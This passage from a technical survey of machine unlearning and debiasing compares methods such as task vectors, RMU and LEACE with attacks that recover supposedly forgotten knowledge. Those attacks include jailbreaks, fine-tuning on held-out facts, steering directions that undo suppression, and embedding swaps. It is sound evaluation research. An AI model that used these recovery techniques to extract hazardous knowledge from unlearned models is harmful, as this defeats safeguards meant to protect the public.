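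Ilharco and colleagues also removed skills from CLIP, a model that labels an image by choosing the caption that best matches it. Subtracting task vectors from the largest version lowered its average accuracy on eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs, from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

A fact is harder to isolate with a task vector than a skill is. Fine-tuning a model on a person's biography teaches it about that person, but also improves its knowledge of biographies in general, and subtracting the resulting vector removes both. The same problem can arise with toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary task vectors could not make Llama 2 7B much less toxic without harming other abilities, because the toxic vector overlapped with vectors for unrelated tasks. Removing the part it shared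 with the vectors of seven other fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, gave better results.

### Subtracting logits

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, left the large model unchanged and trained a small one to correct its output. They start with two identical small models and change only one of them. The combined logits are

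$$z=z_M+\alpha\,(z_{o'}-z_o)$$

where $z_M$ comes from the large model, $z_{o'}$ from the small model in training and $z_o$ from its unchanged twin. This is the DExperts formula, with the changed small model as the expert and its twin as the anti-expert. The correction is zero at first. Training then applies an unlearning objective, such as gradient ascent, to the combined output.

They tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget ten. In the table, "wording" is the percentage of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's answer, and "probability" is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

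| Method | Ten authors to forget: wording | Ten authors to forget: probability | Other 190 authors: wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Retrained without the ten | 38.9 | 15.2 | 95.8 |
| Gradient ascent on the large model | 38.8 | 3.4 | 51.2 |
| Offset with gradient ascent | 38.6 | 15.2 | 41.0 |
| Offset trained on refusals | 36.3 | 91.5 | 72.4 |

Huang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to match the retrained model's score in the first column, so the close match there is not evidence of success. Offset with gradient ascent also matched the retrained model's probability, but it damaged answers about the other 190 authors almost as much as answers about the ten. It did better than gradient ascent on the large model for real authors, with a wording score of 75.0 compared with 52.3.

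The last row clearly shows suppression. Training on replies such as "I don't have that information" stopped the system from giving the correct answers, but the system still assigned them a probability of 91.5, about six times the retrained model's.

The subtraction is harder for facts than for toxicity because a word that reveals a fact is unwanted only in some contexts. An insult is usually undesirable, but a city may be the birthplace of an author the model should forget and also the answer to many legitimate questions. The small models therefore need more specific knowledge than the models trained on comments in DExperts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that the small models must split text into the same tokens as the large one and that the operator needs access to the large model's logits.

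*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trains a small assistant model to memorize the data to be forgotten and unlearn the data to be kept, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the large model's. This avoids gradient ascent on the unwanted facts. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the method produces fewer nonsensical outputs. However, the operator must keep a second model that has memorized the data to be forgotten, which is a serious drawback if the aim is privacy.

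A subtraction can also supply training text for the large model itself. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich at Microsoft used this approach to make a model unlearn Harry Potter. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, found the words that had become more likely, and lowered those words' logits in the original model's predictions. They also replaced names such as "Hogwarts" with generic ones, then fine-tuned the original model on the resulting predictions. This changes the model's weights, so unlike with the offset methods, there is no separate correction to switch off. Ragata and Zhao (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, use the example "Hello. My name is Harry." to explain why Eldan and Russinovich didn't use gradient ascent, which would weaken "my name is" as well as the name.

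### Deleting a direction

Ragata and Zhao present LEACE as an unlearning method, although the experiment they describe removes gender from BERT's representations. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a developer can build such an edit into a model without slowing it down. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, the developer can multiply that matrix by the edit's projection beforehand.

In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) tried to make CLIP forget the group "young women" in photographs of celebrities. CLIP chose among four captions, one each for young women, old women, young men and old men. The researchers used mean projection, which removes each image vector's component along the direction between the average for young women and the average for everyone else. They then rescaled the vectors to length one and applied the same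 projection to the captions.

In the smallest image model, accuracy on young women fell from 98.8% to 64.3%, while average accuracy on the other three groups fell from 54.5% to 33.1%. The deleted direction probably contains information about both gender and age, which the model needs to tell the other groups apart.

Haruna and colleagues attribute the incomplete forgetting to the fact that the two averages nearly coincide in direction, with a cosine of 0.929. They say that LEACE requires the averages to be at right angles, but the theorem only requires them to be equal after the edit. Two averages of length one with this cosine still differ by a vector of length

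$$\sqrt{2-2\times 0.929}\approx 0.38$$

and deleting the line along that vector makes them equal, although the rescaling may undo this slightly.

The accuracy figure is also a poor measure of erasure. A classifier that calls everyone a young woman would score 100% on young women without using any information from the image. Conversely, Haruna and colleagues reached 0% by setting the caption vector for young women to zero, which works like a word filter. The image vectors were unchanged, so a new classifier could use them as well as before. One would have to train a new classifier on the projected vectors to find out what the projection removed.

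This study applied projection, a debiasing method, to unlearning, but its target was still an attribute rather than a fact, since each image either has the label "young woman" or lacks it. To remove a fact such as an author's birthplace, a researcher would first have to decide which representations contain it, and a model may compute it only when a question requires it.

### What the unlearning papers cite

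The evidence of influence is strongest for methods that use logits or projection. Huang and colleagues trace the idea behind their formula to Hinton's 2002 work on combining models, and cite the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues as an earlier use of it. Haruna and colleagues cite INLP and describe their projection as directly inspired by LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP partly in response to the weaknesses of hard debiasing, a method for word vectors.

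Detoxification was a test case for task vectors but apparently not the source of their formula. Suchin Gururangan worked on both RealToxicityPrompts and task arithmetic, but Ilharco and colleagues name research on averaging the weights of different models as their inspiration.

Gradient ascent resembles Quark but was not derived from it. Jang and colleagues cite neither Quark nor any work on debiasing or detoxification, and place their method in the tradition of making image classifiers forget. Yao and colleagues cite Quark and take their measure of fluency from it, but set the method aside in a footnote because it needs examples of good text. They credit gradient ascent to earlier work on unlearning in classifiers.

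## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Researchers have run many recovery tests on two unlearning methods. The first, Eldan and Russinovich's "Who's Harry Potter" (2023), fine-tunes a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. The second is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, and a model that has unlearned this knowledge should score no better than chance.

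RMU fine-tunes a few layers to minimize

$$\|h(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the model's representation at a chosen layer and $h_0$ is the original model's. The text $x_f$ is about the hazardous subject and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The first term pushes representations of hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. Both terms depend only on representations, so the loss can be low even if the weights still hold the facts.

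### Asking in a different way

The easiest way to test whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered is to try a new prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes several early results from such tests. Lynch and colleagues recovered Harry Potter facts from the unlearned model in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions. Models unlearned with RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people could still extract hazardous information with hand-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on RMU models had failed to reach high accuracy, so anyone who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

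Knowledge unlearned through gradient ascent can also be recovered. According to *SoK*, one group found that a model trained to forget the invented authors in TOFU could still give the right answer when the prompt contained only part of the question. Another group used a program to search for strings to add to the questions and recovered 54% of the forgotten facts.

Some attacks are too powerful to serve as tests. An attacker who has the weights can directly optimize the numbers that enter the model's first layer, without using words. *SoK* reports that such inputs can make a model produce text it has never seen. In that case the attack supplies the information, so its success is not evidence that the weights held it.

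### Training on some facts and testing on others

Further training on forgotten facts may teach them to the model again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had instead dated from 1949, and the model's training text had said so. If unlearning removes the fact, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure,

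$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if the weights reveal nothing about the answer. Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts, called $T$.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called $V$.

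Training on $T$ cannot teach the model the answers in $V$. If that training restores accuracy on $V$, the model must have kept those facts, and unlearning had only made it less likely to state them.

Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the broad exam MMLU, and WMDP questions on biology and computer security. From the 3,260 WMDP questions, the researchers removed those that overlapped or tested skills, which left 785, with 628 in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They unlearned plain statements of the facts but tested with multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass just by avoiding one format.

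Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on text to keep. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%, and then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

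The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 70.4% after recovery. If guessing alone would score 25%, the unlearned model would have regained about 83% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

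Training on $T$ brought back most of the historical dates even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in an RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, failed too once the researchers tried a wider range of training settings.

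### Facts that did not come back

The fourth dataset paired invented names with random birth years. These pairs could not have been in Llama's original training data, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them. The recovery rate for the birth years was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

By this test, two fairly simple methods came close to removing the facts. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$. Since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the recovery rate of a model with no knowledge could be 31.2% or a little higher.

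Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. In an earlier draft, they reported that the birth years came back as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different years. With unique names, most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods. The result suggests that a method may pass benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts before trying to remove them, and still fail to remove what a model learned in its original training.

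To check that the attack could recover birth years, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Training on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%, so the attack can recover birth years that are still in the weights, at least when they were learned and unlearned in different layers.

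A failed attack does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest.

### The same design in 2019 and 2024

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test on debiased word vectors has the same structure:

| | Word vectors, 2019 | Language models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of removal | Gender associations | Facts |
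| Attacker trains on | 1,000 debiased words | 628 unlearned facts |
| Attacker tests on | 4,000 other debiased words | 157 other unlearned facts |
| What the attacker trains | A new classifier, with the vectors fixed | The unlearned model itself |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Result | 88.88% accuracy after hard debiasing | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy, for facts from pretraining |

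The two results look alike only by coincidence, since one is an accuracy and the other a ratio. Both tests do fresh training on part of the material and then check the rest, as Elazar and Goldberg did in 2018 with a separately trained attacker. Deeb and Roger cite no work on word vectors, so this similarity is not evidence that such work influenced them.

The newer test supports a stronger conclusion because the 628 facts have nothing in common that would reveal the other 157, as the experiment with the untaught model confirmed for the birth years. In the older test, the classifier learned from the 1,000 words what female-associated and male-associated words have in common, which may include topics such as sport.

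### Restoring one component at a time

Researchers can also find out what unlearning changed by undoing it in one kind of component at a time. Hong, Zou and colleagues did this with LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). For each model, they unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, using gradient difference or preference training (DPO). They took the training passages from OLMo's own training data and a public replication of LLaMA's.

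Hong and colleagues restored the original value vectors, the original activations that scale those vectors, or the original attention outputs, in five consecutive layers at a time. They then compared the model's logits with those of the original model over the next 30 tokens:

$$\text{recovery score}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference after restoring}}{\text{average squared difference before restoring}}$$

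A score of 1 means the output is the same as before unlearning. Restoring the value vectors gave a score of less than 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3 in the middle layers and more than 0.4 in the later ones. Restoring activations in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring activations and attention outputs together gave over 0.9 at best.

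The score for restoring value vectors means little by itself, because even a restored value vector contributes nothing if unlearning has lowered its neuron's activation to zero. The result for activations is more informative. When the old activations were restored, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output, so unlearning cannot have damaged them much. Lee and colleagues had found the same in GPT-2, where DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

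However, the restored activations came from the original model, which could still answer the questions. Putting them into the last layers may also insert the answer. The experiment therefore shows where unlearning acts, but it does not establish that the unlearned model could produce the answer from its own weights. The method is also useless to an attacker, since anyone who has the original activations can query the original model.

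As training with four unlearning methods went on, answers to unrelated questions moved further from the original ones, as did answers about the target concept.

### Reversing unlearning with one direction, in several languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used an attack that does not require retraining the unlearned model or knowing any of the forgotten answers. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught a model its facts in one language, and then used DPO to make the model prefer replies such as "I don't know" when asked about 1% of the dataset's fictional authors. They scored answers by whether they meant the same thing as the correct answer.

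Forgetting in one language often left the facts available in another. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions about the authors to forget. Unlearning changed this score by very different amounts, depending on the language:

| Language of unlearning | Change in score on English questions |
|---|---|
| English | −90 |
| German | −17 |
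| Turkish | −16 |
| Russian | −13 |
| Chinese | −7 |

So a developer who unlearned only the German version would leave most of the English answers intact. Transfer was sometimes much stronger. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when questioned in English, but unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues think the model represents the facts in a form its languages share, but has trouble expressing them in a language other than the one it learned them in. In support of this, they found that before unlearning, the English-taught model's score on German questions rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English.

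To reverse the unlearning, they took other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember, and unlearned those in a separate copy. They then averaged the difference that this made to the representations at each layer. The resulting direction $g$ captures what unlearning does in general and contains nothing about the authors the first model had forgotten. While that first model was answering, they changed its representations $h$ in three consecutive layers to

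$$h'=h-\alpha\,\|h\|\,g$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8. This is the same kind of edit as subtracting a toxic direction, except that it removes the suppression instead of the behavior.

A direction averaged over other authors recovered about half of the lost score in Qwen and about 90% in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. A direction computed only from English questions also restored some answers in the other four languages. The facts must still have been in the weights, because an average over other authors could not have supplied them.

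This is less impressive as a practical attack. Xiang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the number of layers by checking which values recovered the most forgotten answers, so they present their figures as an upper bound. The attacker also needs access to the model's internal representations and, to compute $g$ as they did, the model from before unlearning, which still answers the questions.

These facts were also learned in fine-tuning, like the birth years that Deeb and Roger's attack mostly failed to recover. Fine-tuned knowledge is therefore not always easy to remove. The two experiments used different main unlearning methods and attacks, and TOFU's facts are more varied than birth years, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

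### What the word vectors still hold

Most unlearning methods edit the feed-forward layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that this overlooks the token embeddings, the vectors a language model starts its calculations with. They cite debiasing by Bolukbasi and colleagues and INLP by Ravfogel and colleagues as earlier work on editing such vectors.

Their method, EMBER, looks for directions that the embeddings of related tokens share. It approximates each embedding $e_t$ as a weighted sum of directions $z_i$, and keeps only the largest 1% of the weights for each direction. It then selects directions that belong mainly to tokens from text about the target concept, asks a language model to confirm the choice, and subtracts them:

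$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

$F$ is the set of selected directions, $Y_{i,t}$ is the weight of direction $i$ in token $t$, and $\delta$ sets the strength. Hard debiasing changed nearly every word in the vocabulary, whereas EMBER changes at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama 3.1, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, alone and in combination with other methods. One of these was RMU. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress internal features that respond to the concept, and SNMF edits the feed-forward weights directly. As a recovery test, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few paragraphs about the concept. These are the results on four-option questions for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

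| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The original model scored 84.4%. Both models in the first two rows did no better than guessing after unlearning, but the one without EMBER regained far more accuracy, so a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In the smaller Gemma 2, EMBER lowered the recovered accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

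This is a real improvement in resistance, though most combinations still ended well above the 25% expected from guessing. It also isn't certain that the resistance comes from missing knowledge. When Suslik and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model for the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context. A model that can no longer make sense of the words "Harry Potter" will fail such questions even if its later layers still hold the answers. (It could still talk about Prince Harry.)

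An attacker might get around EMBER's edits. Suslik and colleagues point out that some models use the same table to read tokens and to score the next word. EMBER changes only the copy used for reading, so an attacker could replace it with the intact copy used for scoring. The edits also apply only to English tokens, so the same knowledge may still be accessible in other languages.

### Whether removal is necessary

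*SoK* sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it, much as Bogen and colleagues do. It counts gradient ascent and subtracting a task vector as attempts at removal, and training on refusals and subtracting logits as suppression. It also classifies RMU as suppression, whereas Deeb and Roger describe it as a technique for removing harmful knowledge. If *SoK*'s classification is right, Deeb and Roger's attack on RMU exposed a limit that RMU's design already implied.

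According to *SoK*, gradient ascent also mostly suppresses knowledge, whatever its users intend. Part of the evidence comes from TOFU. Before unlearning, a model has similar representations for the authors it should forget, those it should keep and those it has never seen. Afterwards, the forgotten authors lie far from the other two groups. A model with no knowledge of them would represent them like unseen authors, so the unlearned model must still recognize them. Putting a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also worsens the answer to the ordinary one, as if the forgotten name had become a cue to answer badly.

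*SoK* adds that no theory guarantees removal from a large language model and no experiment can conclusively verify it, because training spreads knowledge over so many weights. It recommends more research on removal but says many commercial products don't need removal if the model does not reproduce the material in expected use. Laws on deleting personal data may require more than that.

Suppression can be enough when people use a model only through a service that its operator controls, as with detoxification during text generation, because users can try new prompts but cannot retrain the model or steer its representations. The operator can also watch for attacks and update the model when someone finds a jailbreak. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they object that nobody can try every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate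 how well suppression works. The argument for suppression also fails if the service lets customers fine-tune the model.

Once a developer releases the weights, those protections are gone. Anyone can retrain the model privately, and the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Deeb and Roger's attack used 628 questions and at most six passes through them. An attacker mainly needs some correct facts from the same field, which may be much easier to find than the facts they want. A low WMDP score is therefore poor evidence that released weights are safe unless the score stays low after retraining.

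### How facts differ from gender and toxicity

A researcher can list facts and test them one by one. A person's randomly chosen birth year has one right answer, and no other sentence in the training text implies it. But one can infer the gender association of "nurse" from "receptionist", "caregiver" and many other words that share its contexts. Toxicity is also hard to delete item by item, and Welbl and colleagues' heavily filtered model could still represent it. The failures of debiasing therefore do not rule out removing a single fact from a model, and the birth years suggest that this is sometimes possible.

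Many real facts lie between these extremes, because the training text repeats them so often. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, a sixth of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They used gradient ascent to unlearn the answers to questions about some of these people. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a sentence from the biography instead of answering a question, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent biographies than on the rare ones. Larger models did just as badly on the questions but kept more of their ability to complete the sentences.

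Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B with real facts, such as the capitals of countries. Facts that were rare in the model's training data were easier to unlearn than facts that appeared at least 100 times as often.

Even a fixed text can be hard to separate from the rest of a training corpus. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, looked for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a corpus used to train language models. Five-word sequences from the corpus covered 94.2% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents, including a computer program and a restaurant review. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched seven-word sequences in a corpus from before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

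This makes it difficult to decide what to unlearn. Jha and colleagues tried to stop six models from reproducing 50 songs and books, using passages that a keyword search had found in a training corpus as the text to forget. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21% for the target works and by 23% for works that were supposed to be unaffected. When the researchers used the test passages themselves as the text to forget, they suppressed the target works almost completely, but they also suppressed other works and harmed some models' general abilities.

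Skills are even harder to test this way. Deeb and Roger note that their method does not cover a capability such as programming, because nobody can easily divide it into parts that reveal nothing about one another. If training on some programming tasks improves a model's performance on others, the gain could come from hidden knowledge or from new learning. Hazardous knowledge can include both isolated facts and skills, so a test that works for birth years may cover only part of it.

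## Leaving the material out of training

Deeb and Roger could easily find a model that had never learned their invented birth years. To get such a model for gender bias, toxic language or hazardous science, someone has to decide before training which texts to change or leave out.

### Tracing a bias to particular articles

The direct way to find out how much a document contributes to a measured bias is to delete it, train the word vectors again and compare. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define the contribution of a document $p$ as

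$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where $B$ is a bias measure, $w$ the vectors from the full corpus and $\tilde w$ the vectors from the corpus without $p$. One of their corpora was 1.4 million New York Times articles, far too many to retrain once for each, so they estimated the new vectors. GloVe fits each word's vector to that word's row of co-occurrence counts. If the rest of the model stays fixed, deleting an article affects only the words whose counts it changes:

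$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

$X_i$ and $\tilde X_i$ are the counts for word $i$ before and after the deletion, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The bracketed term is the change in the slope of the loss, and $H_i$, the curvature of the loss, converts that change into how far the word's vector moves. The bias measure, WEAT, depends on only 32 words here, so the program can skip the others.

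Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting sets of articles and retraining. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985. In the original vectors, the association of science with male words and arts with female words had an effect size of 1.14. Deleting the 1,000 most influential articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. In vectors trained with word2vec instead, deleting the 10,000 most influential articles lowered the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Deleting 10,000 random articles made no significant difference.

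Much of this apparent success for omission comes from a weakness in WEAT that Brunet and colleagues point out themselves. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". An astronomer's obituary increased the bias, and an article on the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it. "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in the study's WEAT lists, so a few articles can move their vectors a long way and change the average. A second measure, the projection of science and arts words onto a gender direction, also shifted as expected. But Brunet and colleagues did not train a classifier to recover gender. Such a classifier would probably still succeed, because over 99% of the articles remained in the corpus and most words would keep their contexts.

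### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps every text and adds a copy with the genders swapped. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave "The doctor ran because he is late" a companion with "she". If $c$ is the swap, and each text $x$ in the training set $D$ has a label $y$, the new training set is

$$D\cup\{(c(x),y):(x,y)\in D\}$$

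Both versions have the same label, so a system gains nothing by treating them differently. A more careful form of the swap leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, since changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth" would make no sense.

They tested this on a small language model by comparing how probable it found each occupation after male and female openings, such as "He is a" and "She is a":

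| Method | Average gap in log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 83.4 |
| Hard debiasing after training | 0.015 | 1,128.2 |
| Swapping, except for named people | 0.029 | 84.0 |
| Swapping everything | 0.008 | 83.6 |

Hard debiasing ruined the model because its other layers had adapted to the original vectors. Swapping everything succeeded partly because the test uses the same swap.

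Lu and colleagues tested a coreference system that continues to adjust its word vectors during training. Hard debiasing of the vectors beforehand reduced the system's gender gap by only 15%, while swapping words in the training text reduced it by 68%. Debiasing the vectors again after training narrowed the gap further, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the system had relearned the bias during training. Debiasing word vectors therefore does little good if training then continues on the text that produced the bias.

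The careful swap leaves text such as "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" unchanged, so the corpus ends up with two copies of it and the stereotype gets stronger. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) give this example in *It's All in the Name*. To address the problem, they paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matched by frequency and by how strongly each is tied to one gender, and swapped the names too. They also tried making the swaps in a random half of the documents instead of adding copies, which avoids doubling the corpus.

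They then repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests on vectors trained on news and on Wikipedia. Plain swapping left the words clustered by gender. With names included and half the documents swapped, a score for how well the clusters matched gender fell by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia a classifier still recovered the words' original gender association with 88.9% accuracy, although this was lower than after any other method in the comparison, including hard debiasing. (Gonen and Goldberg's almost identical figure for hard debiasing comes from different vectors.)

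Ethayarajh and colleagues' equivalence result also covers only the listed words. The swapped corpus comes closest to a retrained baseline for gender, but it is a lenient baseline. A later edit would match training on balanced text even if it left a classifier at 88.9% on the same words.

Swapping preserved legitimate gender information better than projection did. On analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, the best projection method raised the error rate on the news vectors from 9.3% to 27.1%, whereas swapping lowered it slightly. But both approaches depend on word lists. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "breastfeed" has no opposite-gender counterpart, that pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a word for men, and that strict pairs leave out non-binary people.

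### Filtering toxic documents

Toxicity allows a cleaner experiment because a developer can discard whole documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they discarded documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds, then tested how often the models wrote toxic text and how well they could learn to recognize it.

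For the recognition test, they fine-tuned every model on the same labeled examples of offensive language, so any systematic difference had to come from the earlier training. The most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxic text. On every dataset, the best model at recognition was one trained without the *least* toxic documents. Gehman and colleagues risked a different kind of damage when they continued training GPT-2 on harmless text, because that model had already been trained on the toxic documents.

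Filtering also affected question answering that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed | Training text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may come from having less text. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% helped while removing the most toxic 5% hurt. Each model was trained only once, though, so differences of a percent or so may be noise.

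Removing toxic text is difficult partly because it can otherwise be good text. Books scored high on both quality and toxicity, because they contain well-edited sentences as well as strong language and erotic scenes. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of a second corpus, the models' combined score for toxic output fell by 6.2%, and their score for recognizing toxic text fell by 1.3%. The score on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 88.9 to 87.4. A quality filter had the opposite effect to the toxicity filter, making the models better at recognizing toxic text but also causing them to write more of it.

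These losses in recognition are modest, and Welbl and colleagues likewise found that a heavily filtered model still represented toxicity fairly well. But the losses led Longpre and colleagues to suggest that developers should use pretraining to preserve a model's ability to recognize toxicity and restrain its output afterwards.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took that suggestion further. Lee and colleagues had found that preference training bypasses a model's toxic vectors without removing them. If later training can't remove the knowledge, a developer might do better to make it easy to find in the model.

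Their proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a model has to represent more features than its representations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure the entanglement of a feature by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the one for medical terms. Moving a representation 5 units away from toxicity then also moves it 4 units away from medical terms. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is 1 unit.

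Rare features should be the most entangled, on this account, because training gives the model little reason to reserve a direction for them. Li and colleagues tried this out on a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features with 4 numbers. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it dropped sharply towards the average of about 0.8 as they added more examples. Some overlap is unavoidable: with 12 directions in 4 dimensions, the lowest possible value for the largest overlap is

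$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abuse. The forum's share ranged from zero to 25%. Linear probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate on average in the model with 25% forum text than in the one with none, and more of its attention heads gave very accurate probes. These results show that toxicity was easier to read from the representations, but not that the toxic direction overlapped less with other features, as the mechanism requires. They measured that overlap only in the toy model.

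To detoxify the models, they shifted the output of 30 attention heads along directions found by probes while the model was writing. They also tried preference training (DPO). Toxicity here is a score from 0 to 100 on prompts from two collections, and the last column is next-word loss on ordinary web text:

| Training text and later method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
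| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% forum text, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum text, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% forum text, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

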